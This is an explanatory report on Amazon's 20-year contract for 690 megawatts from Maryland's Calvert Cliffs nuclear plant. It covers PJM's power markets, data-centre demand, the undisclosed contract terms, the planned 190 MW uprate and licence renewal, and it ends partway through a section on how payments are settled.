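# Amazon's 690-megawatt contract for power from the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant

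## The plant, the two companies and the electricity market

Calvert Cliffs is a nuclear power plant in Lusby, Maryland, on the western shore of the Chesapeake Bay. Constellation Energy, the largest nuclear company in the United States, owns the plant. On 30 September 2026, Constellation (2026) announced a 20-year agreement to sell Amazon 690 megawatts from the plant, including 190 megawatts that it cannot yet produce.

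Calvert Cliffs is Maryland's only nuclear plant. Its two reactors joined the grid in 1975 and 1976, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026). Both are pressurised water reactors, the most common type in the world. Water pumped through the core stays liquid under high pressure and carries heat to a second circuit, where steam forms and drives a turbine. The reactors' current licences expire in 2034 and 2036.

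Constellation (2025) puts the output of the two reactors at up to 1,790 megawatts. In another release, the company gave 1,756 megawatts without explaining the difference. Gaps of this size are common because a reactor makes slightly less electricity when its cooling water is warm, and companies sometimes quote the summer figure and sometimes the winter one. The 190 new megawatts would be added to the 1,790.

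The plant employs more than 800 people and pays $23 million a year in property taxes. It produces roughly 40% of the electricity generated in Maryland and 80% of the clean electricity generated there. Maryland uses much more electricity than it generates and imports the rest, so Calvert Cliffs covers a smaller share of the state's consumption.

### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and capacity

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of producing or using electricity, much as litres per minute is a rate of flow. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour. At full output, Calvert Cliffs produces 1,790 MWh every hour, or about 15.7 million MWh over a year without interruption.

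No power plant runs at full output all the time. A plant's capacity factor is the energy it produces as a share of what it would produce at constant full output. American reactors usually exceed 90%, because they stop mainly to refuel, and at 90% Calvert Cliffs would produce about 14.1 million MWh a year. A solar farm with the same maximum output in the same part of the country would have a capacity factor of perhaps 20%, so it would have much less energy to sell.

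In the market where Calvert Cliffs sells, "capacity" on its own means the output that the grid operator can count on when supply is tightest. The operator calculates it by reducing a plant's maximum output to reflect how well the plant is likely to perform in the riskiest hours. Reactors keep nearly all of their rating, while solar farms lose most of theirs because many of those hours fall on dark winter mornings.

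### PJM and its two markets

The grid operator is PJM Interconnection, which directs the high-voltage network serving 67 million people in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM decides from minute to minute which power plants run, plans new transmission, and operates the wholesale markets where plants earn their money, but it does not own the plants or the lines. Calvert Cliffs sells into two of these markets, one for energy and one for capacity.

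In the energy market, which trades megawatt-hours, generators offer their output for each hour of the following day at a price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough to meet demand. The most expensive accepted offer sets the price that every accepted generator receives, with adjustments where power lines are congested. A reactor has low fuel costs and cannot easily vary its output, so it runs at almost any price and receives the market price. That price usually depends on a gas-fired plant's offer. A nuclear plant's income therefore changes with the cost of gas and the weather, neither of which affects its running costs.

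In the capacity market, PJM pays power plants to commit to being available in a future year. It estimates peak demand for that year, adds a reserve, and holds an auction for the commitments. Winning plants receive a fixed sum per megawatt for every day of the year, whether or not they run, and face penalties if they fail in an emergency. PJM charges the cost to the companies that supply electricity to homes and businesses, except where those companies have their own plants or have already fixed their costs by contract.

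The most recent of these auctions, held in July 2026, covers the twelve months from June 2028. PJM bought 138,318 MW at $325 per megawatt-day (PJM, 2026). That is about $118,600 a year for each megawatt of accredited capacity. For a plant running at full output all year, it works out to about $13.50 per MWh, in addition to what the plant earns from selling energy.

The price was less than a tenth as high four delivery years earlier. The figures come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

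| Delivery year | Auction price ($ per MW-day) | PJM's estimate without the temporary cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | not applicable |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | not applicable |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 388.57 |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 529.80 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 554.72 |

Some of the first jump probably reflects bookkeeping, because PJM adopted a stricter way of accrediting plants for 2025/26, which shrank the supply it could count. The last three prices are all at a ceiling that PJM set in coordination with the region's governors and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets. The right-hand column gives PJM's estimates of where prices would have settled without the ceiling. PJM reran each auction with the offers it had received, but it cautions that sellers might have bid differently if there had been no ceiling. Even so, $325 clearly understates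 how scarce capacity has become.

PJM aims to hold enough capacity that a shortage occurs about once in ten years. Its auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 MW short of that standard. The auction for the year before fell short by about 6,500 MW, and the region as a whole had never fallen short before that. PJM expects to run with thinner reserves and more risk, though blackouts won't necessarily follow. The 2028/29 auction brought in only 317 MW from new power plants and 208 MW from uprates, which are increases in the output of existing plants. The 190 MW planned at Calvert Cliffs is nearly as much as all the uprates in that auction combined.

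### Demand, and the doubt about it

The squeeze was caused by a change in demand that PJM did not foresee. As late as 2021, PJM expected the summer peak to grow by 0.3% a year, according to E&E News in *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*. In its January forecast, PJM (2026) expects growth of 3.6% a year. The peak would rise by 65,733 MW in ten years, to 222,106 MW in 2036, an increase equal to about 37 plants the size of Calvert Cliffs. PJM's highest recorded summer peak is 165,000 MW, set in 2006.

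Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run cloud services and AI, account for most of the growth. PJM has said that their demand alone could rise by 70,000 MW by 2038, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026). Data centres run day and night, so they raise demand at all hours, not just at the summer peaks that air conditioners produce. This helps explain why PJM expects total energy use to grow by 5.3% a year, well ahead of peak demand. Average demand, the year's energy use divided by its hours, would rise from about 62% of the summer peak in 2026 to about 74% in 2036.

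These costs have already reached the wholesale market. Howland (2026) reported in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that PJM's total wholesale costs had risen 46%, to $56.7 billion, in the part of 2026 that Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, had counted by late August. The monitor attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

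It is unclear how much of the demand will materialize, because PJM relies on local utilities to report large new customers, and a developer may ask several utilities for a connection while intending to build only once. PJM therefore now gives little weight to near-term projects that lack a firm commitment, and its January forecast was lower than the previous year's for every year through 2032. By the autumn, utilities had cut their estimates further. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW to cover the shortfall, but analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought it might now need as little as 630 MW, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.

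The dispute has since spread to the next capacity auction, which PJM scheduled for December 2026. Howland (2026) reported on 19 November, in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, that state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor had asked PJM to postpone it until the forecast leaves data centres out. They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. PJM's next full forecast is due in January 2027. It will follow a review of how likely each project is to go ahead, which *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) describes as tougher. Anyone who signed a 20-year power contract in 2026 was therefore relying on a forecast that PJM was still revising.

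### The seller, the buyer and the long-term contract

Constellation sells its power in competition with other generators. Until the late 1990s, most American utilities owned both the power plants and the wires, and state regulators set prices that covered the cost of both. Several states then separated generation from the wires business. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission notes that its state required utilities to separate generation from their other services and has since relied on PJM's markets for supply. Maryland made a similar change in 1999. Constellation has no captive customers and no regulator to guarantee that it recovers its costs, so it bears the loss when prices are low and keeps the gain when they are high.

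Constellation also sells electricity directly to customers. Its *Central Illinois Rallies to Celebrate a New Era* (2025) reports about 2.5 million customer accounts, with customers including three-quarters of the hundred largest American companies by revenue. The company also has gas-fired plants through its Calpine business, which supplies data centres in Texas.

Amazon is involved in the deal mainly as the owner of Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing business that rents out computing power from its data centres. Its largest cluster of data centres is in northern Virginia and another large one is in Ohio, both inside PJM. In 2025 Amazon joined other large energy users in pledging to support at least tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050.

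Such a seller and buyer usually sign a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to buy a plant's output on agreed terms. In its simplest form, a PPA replaces a changing market price with a fixed one. At a hypothetical fixed price of $60 per MWh, the buyer would pay $20 per MWh more than the market price in a year when the market averaged $40, and $20 less in a year when it averaged $80. The seller would gain in the first year and lose in the second. Neither side knows whether market prices will mostly be above or below the fixed price, but each accepts the risk of a bad deal in exchange for a predictable cost or income.

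The steady income can determine whether a reactor's owner invests in the plant at all. New turbines or another 20 years on a licence take decades to pay for themselves, and energy prices are hard to predict even a few years out. Constellation signed a 20-year contract with Meta for 1,121 MW from its Clinton plant in Illinois (Constellation, 2025). The contract begins in June 2027, after the end of a state programme that subsidised the plant at electricity customers' expense, and supports the renewal of the plant's licence.

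The buyer generally gets more than energy. Walmart will buy energy, capacity and "environmental attributes", the right to claim the power as emissions-free, under an agreement for 176 MW from Constellation's Dresden plant, also in Illinois (Walmart, 2026). Companies with climate targets want that right, and owning capacity gives a company some protection against capacity prices like those in the last few auctions.

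Existing reactors suit data centres because they produce power at a nearly constant rate, matching demand that hardly varies over the day, and emit no carbon dioxide while running. They also already have a grid connection, whereas a new plant must wait for one and a new reactor can take a decade or more to build. Because old plants are closing and replacements are slow to arrive, other large, dependable sources of power that are already running are hard to find in PJM.

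However, most of this output was already going to the grid before the technology companies sought to buy it. The Walmart and Meta agreements each involve only about 30 MW of additional generation. Microsoft's 20-year contract for the restart of Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, which Constellation announced in 2024, is an exception because it would restore about 835 MW that the grid had lost. But that contract depended on a closed reactor that was still fit to restart, and the country has very few of those.

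## What Amazon and Constellation agreed

Constellation announced the Amazon contract on 30 September 2026. Most news coverage appeared the next day, including *Amazon nuclear power deal unlocks $3bn Maryland investment* (Holloway, 2026) and *Amid AI boom and aided by Amazon, Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant* (Gardner and Willis, 2026). Within a week Constellation also had a 20-year contract with Google, according to *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026).

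The companies disclosed the outline of the deal:

- The power purchase agreement lasts 20 years.
- Amazon buys 690 MW.
- Of that total, 190 MW comes from uprates that Constellation expects to complete between 2030 and 2032.
- The agreement supports more than $3 billion of investment in the plant.
- A related retail supply agreement, which is a contract to supply electricity to a customer's own sites, covers Amazon's operations in PJM.

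### How much of the power is new

Calvert Cliffs already produces about 500 MW of the contracted power, and the uprates would supply the rest. The table compares the two parts, assuming the plant runs at a 95% capacity factor.

| | Existing output | Output from uprates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power (MW) | 500 | 190 | 690 |
| Share of the contract | 72.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Energy per year (million MWh) | 4.16 | 1.58 | 5.74 |

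Additional output makes up a larger share of Amazon's purchase than of Walmart's from Dresden (17%) or Meta's from Clinton (less than 3%), two of Constellation's other recent contracts. Even so, nearly three-quarters of Amazon's purchase is power that the grid already has. This is easy to miss because Constellation's headline gives the 190 MW and omits the 690 MW. *Amazon, Constellation sign 20-year PPA to expand Maryland nuclear plant* (Mirza, 2026) also leads with the expansion.

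Once the uprates are complete, the plant will produce 1,980 MW. Amazon's 690 MW will be about 35% of that, leaving Constellation 1,290 MW to sell to other customers. Without the contract and the uprates, it would have 1,790 MW to sell them.

The energy figure is 690 MW multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year and by a capacity factor of 95%. That comes to about 5.7 million MWh, roughly what 550,000 average American homes use in a year. At a capacity factor of 90%, it would be 5.4 million MWh. Over 20 years at 95%, Amazon would buy about 115 million MWh.

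Those figures assume a "unit-contingent" contract, under which Amazon takes a share of whatever the plant produces and receives less when a reactor stops. Under a "firm" contract, the seller owes a fixed quantity and has to find replacement power if its own plant falls short. Calvert Cliffs could support a firm contract fairly easily, because plants with two reactors normally refuel them one at a time, and after the uprates each reactor should produce about 990 MW, more than Amazon's whole purchase. A firm contract for 690 MW would supply just over 6 million MWh a year. The companies have not said which kind of contract they signed.

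### The 20 years and the $3 billion

The 20-year contract will outlast the plant's current licences, which expire in 2034 and 2036. Even if deliveries had begun on the day of the announcement, the licences would have covered only about eight years of the contract at the first reactor and ten at the second. To supply Amazon from Calvert Cliffs for the full term, Constellation needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to renew both licences. A 20-year renewal would let the reactors run until 2054 and 2056, long enough to cover the full contract if it starts by 2034.

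World Nuclear News reports that the agreement "will allow" the $3 billion investment, but that wording does not establish that Amazon is providing the money. In an ordinary power purchase agreement, the plant's owner pays for the work and recovers the cost by selling power. If this agreement works the same way, Amazon would be promising to buy the power, which makes the investment less risky and may help Constellation borrow.

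It is also unclear what the $3 billion will pay for, as World Nuclear News gives no breakdown. If it all went on the 190 MW uprate, the cost would be nearly $16 million per megawatt, about the same as for the newest large reactors in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. An uprate should be much cheaper than a new reactor, because the reactor, buildings and grid connection already exist. The $3 billion therefore probably includes other work, such as replacing ageing equipment so that the plant can run for another 20 years.

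### What the companies have not disclosed

The largest omission is the price. World Nuclear News quotes Constellation's announcement at some length but doesn't give the price per megawatt-hour or indicate whether it is fixed, rises with inflation or follows the market. Sellers rarely publish these terms because the next customer would use them in negotiations.

World Nuclear News gives no start date for Amazon's contract either, although Constellation announced one for Meta's, and Walmart's has two 15-year terms, one starting in 2029 and the other in 2030. Amazon's may start between 2029 and 2032. Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026) reports that, in August, Constellation's executives said the company had signed nuclear contracts for roughly 920 MW during the second quarter, all starting in that period. They named only Walmart, which accounts for 176 MW. The other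 744 MW or so could include Amazon's 690 MW, but the fit may be a coincidence.

The start date matters because the uprates will not be ready before 2030. If deliveries begin earlier, Amazon might receive 500 MW at first and the other 190 MW as Constellation completes the uprates. Amazon has accepted a gradual start in its contract with Talen Energy for 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Those deliveries will increase to the full amount no later than 2032, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*.

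Constellation could also deliver all 690 MW from the first day, because the plant already produces more than twice that amount. Amazon would then be buying existing output until the uprates were finished. This would make only a modest difference to Amazon. If deliveries began at 500 MW in January 2029 and rose to 690 MW in January 2032, Amazon would receive about 110 million MWh over 20 years, compared with 115 million if it received the full amount from the start. But full delivery from the start would leave other buyers in PJM with 190 MW less in each of those three years, when PJM already expects to be short of capacity.

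It is also unclear what happens if the uprates are late or the NRC refuses a required approval. Contracts for output that does not yet exist usually set a deadline. A seller that misses it may owe damages or have to supply the power from another plant, or the buyer may be free to take less. If Amazon could take less, its purchase might shrink to about 500 MW, all of it existing output. It would be more serious if the NRC refused to renew the licences, because production at the site would then end well before the 20 years were up.

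World Nuclear News describes Amazon's purchase only as 690 MW of power, which could mean energy alone or, as in Walmart's contract, energy plus capacity and environmental attributes. At the price in PJM's latest auction, 690 MW of capacity would bring in around $80 million a year. Amazon is probably buying the attributes too, because it describes the deal as an investment in carbon-free energy, and a company normally needs to own the attributes before it can count a plant's output towards its climate targets. However, its description of the deal doesn't make clear whether they are included.

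The retail supply agreement is the least documented part. Constellation has said that it will support Amazon's operations in PJM, which could include warehouses and offices as well as data centres. World Nuclear News does not report which sites the agreement serves, how long it lasts or how much electricity it covers, and the quantity may differ from 690 MW. Adding the two agreements together could count the same power twice, because the retail agreement may be how Amazon receives the power it buys under the main contract.

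Further detail is most likely to appear in Constellation's quarterly and annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American public companies, but these reports may leave much of it out. Companies generally have to file major contracts that fall outside their ordinary business, but selling electricity is Constellation's ordinary business. Even when a company files a contract, it can usually black out the price if publishing it would harm the company commercially.

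### Commitments and hopes

Constellation and Amazon have signed two contracts that commit Amazon to buying and Constellation to selling, but they have not made the full terms public. The rest of the announcement depends on work that Constellation has not finished and approvals that it does not yet have.

The uprates are the firmest of these plans because they have a size and a completion window, and Constellation has already sold the output. If Constellation fails to deliver, it will lose the income from 190 MW and may owe Amazon compensation. The announcement alone does not show that Constellation is legally required to build them.

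Constellation was more guarded about the licences, saying that Amazon's commitment would "help provide" the "revenue certainty to relicence the plant for another 20 years". The company evidently intends to seek renewal, and a contract that runs past 2036 gives it a strong reason to do so, but the NRC will decide whether to grant it.

Constellation has expressed only a hope of building new reactors. It said the revenue would help it to "make progress toward" developing new clean power plants at Calvert Cliffs, without giving a size, date, design or budget, or specifying that the plants would be nuclear. Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, was a little more specific when he called the agreement a foundation for future investment in "advanced nuclear technologies".

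In November 2025, before the Amazon contract, Constellation (2025) offered Maryland a set of possible projects that included "up to 4,000 megawatts of new and existing nuclear projects". Nearly half of that total was the existing plant, which licence renewal would keep open. The other 2,000 MW was new nuclear capacity that Constellation said it would "explore" building at Calvert Cliffs. The company described all the projects as potential investments that needed customer support. Amazon has now provided that support for the existing plant and its uprates. The 690 MW in Amazon's contract includes nothing from new reactors, so Constellation would need another source of income before it could build them.

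Both companies presented the agreement as a benefit to the public. Dominguez said it showed how "private investment can strengthen critical energy infrastructure" and would support the plant's operation for generations. Constellation gains the revenue certainty it mentioned in connection with the licences, because it will have a buyer for about a third of the plant's output for two decades.

Kerry Person, the Amazon Web Services vice president responsible for data centre delivery, said that the deal would sustain and expand Maryland's largest source of carbon-free energy and support hundreds of jobs. Person also said that it "brings significant new generation to the regional grid". The 190 MW will be new once Constellation has built it, but the grid already receives the other 500 MW. In the published statement, Person did not mention the most direct benefit to Amazon, a long-term supply of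 electricity in a region where power is becoming scarce.

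## How the plant gains 190 megawatts and 20 more years

Constellation plans to raise the output of Calvert Cliffs from 1,790 MW to 1,980 MW, an increase of 10.6%, without building another reactor. The extra power has to come from changes to the equipment that turns the reactors' heat into electricity.

### From heat to electricity

Each reactor is licensed to produce up to 2,737 megawatts of heat. Splitting uranium atoms heats the water around the fuel, and pumps send that water to two steam generators, which are tall vessels containing thousands of thin tubes. The hot water flows through the tubes and boils a separate supply of water outside them. The steam drives a turbine, which turns a generator, and a transformer raises the voltage for the transmission lines. A condenser uses water from the Chesapeake Bay to turn the steam back into liquid, which pumps return to the steam generators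 as "feedwater".

At full output, the two reactors together produce 5,474 MW of heat. About a third of it becomes electricity (1,790 MW), and nearly all the rest warms the bay. An owner can get more electricity by measuring the heat more precisely, producing more of it, or converting a larger share of it.

Precise measurement helps because the licence limits a reactor's heat output, which operators have to calculate, mainly from the flow and temperature of the feedwater. To allow for errors, NRC rules traditionally made owners show that a reactor would be safe at 2% above its licensed power. An owner with better flow meters can show that its error is smaller and ask the NRC to raise the limit by the difference. If the error is at most 0.6%, the limit can rise by 1.4%.

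A reactor produces more heat by splitting more atoms. The owner typically loads more fresh fuel, or fuel with more of the uranium that splits easily, and the water leaves the core hotter. The steam generators then make more steam, which may require larger pumps, a different turbine, a more powerful generator and a new transformer. The owner must also show that the safety systems could remove the extra heat in an accident.

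Better turbines usually get a few percent more power from the same steam. The reactor's heat output does not change, so the owner does not need a higher limit from the NRC.

The NRC sorts increases in a reactor's licensed heat output into three categories. The table combines the limits in the NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* with figures from *LWR Fleet Uprate and Capacity Expansion Opportunities* (Fidlow, 2026), a study by the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy for Idaho National Laboratory.

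| Category | Usual size | Typical cost per kilowatt | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Under 2% | About $1,400 | 2–3 years |
| Stretch | Up to 7% | More than $3,000 | 5–7 years |
| Extended | 7% to 20% | Similar to stretch | Similar to stretch |

A stretch uprate uses spare capacity in the original design. An extended uprate goes further and usually requires major new equipment.

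### The likely method at Calvert Cliffs

Constellation has not said which of these methods it will use. In November 2025, it attributed the 190 MW only to "new equipment and technology". Constellation and earlier owners have already used the easier methods, which narrows the possibilities.

The first two entries in the NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* are 5.5% stretch uprates for the plant's two reactors in 1977. Each reactor gained another 1.4% in 2009, mainly through what the NRC described as more accurate measurement of feedwater flow. Together, the increases raised each reactor's limit on heat output by 6.9%, from 2,560 MW to 2,737 MW.

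Even perfect flow meters would therefore allow only about 17 MW more heat per reactor, adding 11 MW of electricity for the whole plant. The stretch margin is also nearly used up, since the usual ceiling for pressurised water reactors is about 107% of original power, according to Fidlow.

New turbines alone could not supply the extra 190 MW. To do so, they would have to convert 36% of the reactors' heat into electricity, up from just under 33% now. The most efficient new pressurised water reactors reach about that level, but they were designed for it from the start.

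Most of the increase therefore probably has to come from producing more heat, through an extended uprate. An extended uprate is harder for pressurised water reactors than for boiling water reactors, the other common American type, in which steam forms inside the reactor. Fidlow notes that uprates of pressurised water reactors often stop at around 10% above original power, because going further can require new steam generators. At Calvert Cliffs, stopping there would add only about 50 MW of electricity.

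However, some pressurised water reactors have gone well past 10%. The closest precedent is the St. Lucie plant in Florida, whose two reactors have the same basic design as those at Calvert Cliffs, started with the same licensed heat and received the same 5.5% stretch uprates. In 2012 the NRC approved another 11.9% for each, raising it to 3,020 MW of heat. If each Calvert Cliffs reactor went to 3,020 MW and converted heat as efficiently as it does now, the plant would gain about 185 MW of electricity. This is so close to 190 MW that Constellation may well have St. Lucie's power level in mind.

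The plant could also reach the same total by raising its reactors' heat output by 7% and the efficiency of converting that heat to electricity by 3.4%. If the steam generators, last replaced in 2002 and 2003, can handle the extra heat, the uprate will be far simpler than if Constellation has to replace them again.

### Approvals and timetable

To raise the heat limit, Constellation needs the NRC to amend both reactors' licences. In its application, the company has to analyse how the fuel, pressure vessel, piping and emergency cooling would behave at the higher power, in normal running and in accidents. The NRC's technical staff, lawyers and managers review the analyses before approving an uprate, and members of the public can ask for a hearing. Constellation may also need changes to its state permit for releasing warm water. If the uprate came entirely from more reactor heat, the plant would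 send about 390 MW more waste heat into the bay.

Constellation still appears to be preparing its application. The NRC's March 2026 *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* lists twelve planned Constellation applications, counted by reactor, but Constellation has kept the plants' names confidential. Seven of the applications are for measurement uprates and five are for extended uprates. If Calvert Cliffs is on the list for a heat increase large enough to supply most of the 190 MW, it must be among the extended uprates. Constellation planned to file two of those in the last quarter of 2027. They could be for Calvert Cliffs, which has two nearly identical reactors, but Constellation owns other plants that fit.

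Three closed meetings between the NRC and Constellation may also relate to the uprate. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) listed one in February about possible uprates at unnamed plants. The NRC (2026) scheduled another for 14 May about a planned licence amendment at Calvert Cliffs. The NRC's *Notice of closed meeting with Constellation Energy Generating, LLC* (2026) listed a third for 1 October, the morning after the Amazon announcement, about "upcoming license amendment requests" for the plant. The NRC did not say whether either Calvert Cliffs meeting was about the uprate, and owners request amendments for many other reasons.

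The completion window of 2030 to 2032 fits the plant's refuelling schedule. Each reactor shuts down to refuel every two years, Unit 1 in even years and Unit 2 in odd years. Constellation can do the largest jobs only during these shutdowns, which fall in 2030 and 2032 for Unit 1 and in 2031 for Unit 2. It could install some of the equipment earlier, in 2028 and 2029.

The window also fits Fidlow's estimate that extended uprates take five to seven years, if those years are counted from November 2025, when Constellation proposed the uprate. Counted from the signing of the Amazon contract, the same estimate gives late 2031 to late 2033. Constellation started some work early. In February 2025, it announced spending of about $100 million on electrical systems and other equipment, partly to make a future increase in output possible (Constellation, 2025).

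The length of the NRC's review is harder to predict. Nuclear Engineering International's *New plant from old*, an older trade article, put the usual time for stretch and extended uprates at 12 to 16 months. But according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2025), the industry's trade association, the NRC later spent 31 months on the extended uprate at Nine Mile Point 2 and 23 months on the one at Peach Bottom, both now Constellation plants. The industry and the NRC have since been discussing a 12-month review, which the institute's *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews* sets out.

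If Constellation applied at the end of 2027, a 12-month review would finish at the end of 2028, well before the first refuelling in the window. A 31-month review would finish in mid-2030. Unit 1 normally refuels early in the year, so it might then have to wait until 2032 for fuel suited to the higher power.

### Renewing the licences

The uprate makes little commercial sense unless the NRC also lets the plant run longer. Unit 1's licence expires on 31 July 2034 and Unit 2's on 13 August 2036. If Constellation finished the work in 2030 and 2031, each reactor would have only four or five years to earn back the cost.

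The Amazon contract would also outlast the present licences. If deliveries began in January 2030, the uprated Unit 2 could keep supplying all 690 MW after Unit 1 closed, except while refuelling. But Unit 2's licence expires in August 2036, when the contract would still have more than 13 years left.

The NRC initially licensed American reactors for 40 years and can renew a licence for up to 20 years at a time. In March 2000, Calvert Cliffs became the first American nuclear plant to receive a renewal, which extended the reactors' lives from 40 years to 60. Constellation now needs a second renewal, called a subsequent licence renewal, to extend them to 80. The additional years would start when the current licences expire and run to 2054 and 2056, so applying early would not shorten the extension.

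The NRC first checks that the application is complete enough to review. If it is, the agency formally accepts it and gives the public 60 days to request a hearing. It then conducts a safety review and an environmental review. The safety review concentrates on ageing, especially in parts that are difficult or impossible to replace. For example, neutrons gradually make the steel of the reactor vessel more brittle, so the owner has to show that it will stay tough enough for another 20 years. An uprate complicates this calculation because a more powerful core produces more neutrons.

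These reviews have become faster. The NRC's *Constellation Energy Generation, LLC; Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant* (2024) allowed 18 months for a second renewal without a hearing and 30 months with one. The agency now aims to decide within 12 months of accepting an application, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC accepts Ginna SLR application as Constellation seeks 20-year extension*. It met that target in 2026 for the Hatch and Robinson plants. In December 2025 it also approved a second renewal for Constellation's Dresden plant, according to the company's *Nuclear License Renewal*.

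Constellation does not seem to have applied to renew the Calvert Cliffs licences yet. In late 2026, *Calvert Cliffs Clean Energy Center*, the company's page about the plant, still described the Amazon deal as helping to "position" it for relicensing. Normally, an owner that applies at least five years before a licence expires may keep running the reactor past the expiry date until the NRC decides. In November 2024 the NRC shortened this to three years for Calvert Cliffs, so Constellation can apply as late as 31 July 2031 for Unit 1 and 13 August 2033 for Unit 2 and keep the same protection. It has good reason to apply sooner, since otherwise it would be spending heavily on reactors without knowing how long they could run.

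The NRC is unlikely to refuse the renewal, as it has never rejected one after a full review. But it can reverse an approval. In 2022 it withdrew the 20 additional years it had granted to the Peach Bottom plant, after deciding that its standard environmental analysis did not cover second renewals. The agency has since revised that analysis, so the same problem is less likely at Calvert Cliffs.

### What the $3 billion covers

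The costs of other uprates suggest roughly how much of the $3 billion might go toward the extra 190 MW. At Fidlow's minimum of $3,000 per kilowatt, the uprate would cost $570 million. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* puts Google's deal at $4.3 billion for 890 MW, and at that rate 190 MW would cost about $920 million. Even if the uprate cost $1.5 billion, half of the $3 billion would be left for other work.

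Much of the remainder is probably for keeping the plant running into the 2050s. Large components wear out, and some of the control equipment is hard to maintain because its makers no longer supply parts. Constellation's *Calvert Cliffs Refueling Outage Delivers Close to 90 Million in Upgrades* (2026) describes nearly $90 million of smaller upgrades, including a new transformer, made during a 27-day shutdown of Unit 1 early that year. Some of this spending may belong to the $100 million programme of 2025. It is unclear whether Constellation counts either towards the $3 billion.

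The uprate and the life extension partly overlap because one purchase can serve both, which is a good reason to do them together. If a turbine needs replacing anyway, Constellation can buy one that also handles more steam, and only the difference in price counts as a cost of the uprate.

### How earlier uprates went

The NRC has approved 172 uprates at US reactors since 1977, adding about 8,000 MW, roughly the output of eight large reactors. Only 34 of these were extended uprates, but they account for about half of the added power.

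Most of that experience is now old. The NRC last approved an extended uprate in August 2017, for the three reactors at Browns Ferry in Alabama, and has approved only measurement uprates since. Cheap gas and low power prices made larger projects hard to justify. Many of the engineers and suppliers who worked on them no longer do this work, so Constellation will have to rely partly on people doing it for the first time.

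The larger projects of the last wave often ran over budget. Florida Power & Light added just over 500 MW at St. Lucie and Turkey Point, which, like Calvert Cliffs, each have two pressurised water reactors. That was more than it had planned, but the cost rose from an early estimate of less than $2 billion to more than $3 billion, or around $6,000 per kilowatt. At the Monticello plant in Minnesota, Xcel Energy estimated in 2008 that an uprate and related life-extension work would cost $320 million. It spent about $665 million and waited until December 2013 for the NRC's approval.

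These companies could ask state regulators to let them recover the money from electricity customers, though Minnesota's regulators later denied Xcel a return on part of the overrun. Constellation has no such customers, so its shareholders will pay for any overrun at Calvert Cliffs unless the contract requires Amazon to share the risk.

Occasionally an uprate fails altogether. The NRC approved a small measurement uprate at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska in January 2004, but the maker of the new flow meters then warned that they might be inaccurate, and the owner asked for its old limit back within four months. In 2009 the owner of Crystal River in Florida cut through the concrete containment building to replace the steam generators ahead of a planned uprate. The concrete cracked, and the plant never ran again. Calvert Cliffs would face that kind of risk only if its steam generators had to be replaced.

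Equipment could also arrive late. Fidlow interviewed suppliers and found that turbines, generators, transformers and feedwater heaters all have long lead times, partly because the American nuclear supply chain has shrunk. Constellation will also have to compete for equipment. The NRC's list of expected applications totals about 2,400 MW of uprates, and companies building gas plants and power lines want many of the same transformers. Because each reactor refuels only every two years, a turbine that arrives a few months late could delay part of the uprate by two years. If Unit 2 missed its 2031 shutdown, the work would have to wait until 2033, outside the window Constellation has announced.

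### The possible new reactors

Constellation's proposal to explore 2,000 MW of new reactors at Calvert Cliffs is much less advanced than the uprate. The company has not chosen a design or announced an application to build. Choosing a design, obtaining a licence and building the reactors would take most of a decade even if everything went well, so they are unlikely to produce power before the late 2030s.

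An earlier attempt to expand the site got further but failed. In 2007 and 2008, UniStar, a joint venture between an earlier Constellation company and the French utility EDF, applied to build a third reactor of about 1,600 MW. The NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the Combined License Application* shows that the agency accepted both parts of the application for review. But Constellation left the project in 2010 after failing to agree on terms for a federal loan guarantee. EDF then owned all of UniStar, and American law bars foreign companies from controlling a reactor. The NRC refused to license the project under that ownership, and UniStar withdrew its application in 2015.

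## How the power reaches Amazon

Calvert Cliffs sends all its electricity into the PJM grid and will continue to under the Amazon contract, according to InternetUA's *Amazon уклала 20-річну угоду на постачання 690 МВт електроенергії у США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report by the energy news site OilPrice. Amazon's data centres and warehouses will keep drawing power from the grid through each site's local utility.

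Nobody can trace electricity from one plant to one customer, because all the generators on the grid run in sync and together maintain the voltage that drives current through everything connected to it. Power leaving the plant in Lusby spreads over every available line, and much of it serves demand nearby. If a reactor at Calvert Cliffs shuts down suddenly, an Amazon data centre in Ohio keeps running, because other plants raise their output. Apart from adding 190 MW, the contract doesn't change these flows. It mainly determines who pays whom, and perhaps who can claim the power as clean.

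### What the two agreements can do

The companies have not explained how they settle payments under their power purchase agreement. In many such contracts, the plant's owner sells its output to PJM each hour at the market price for the plant's location, and one company then pays the other the difference between that price and the contract price.

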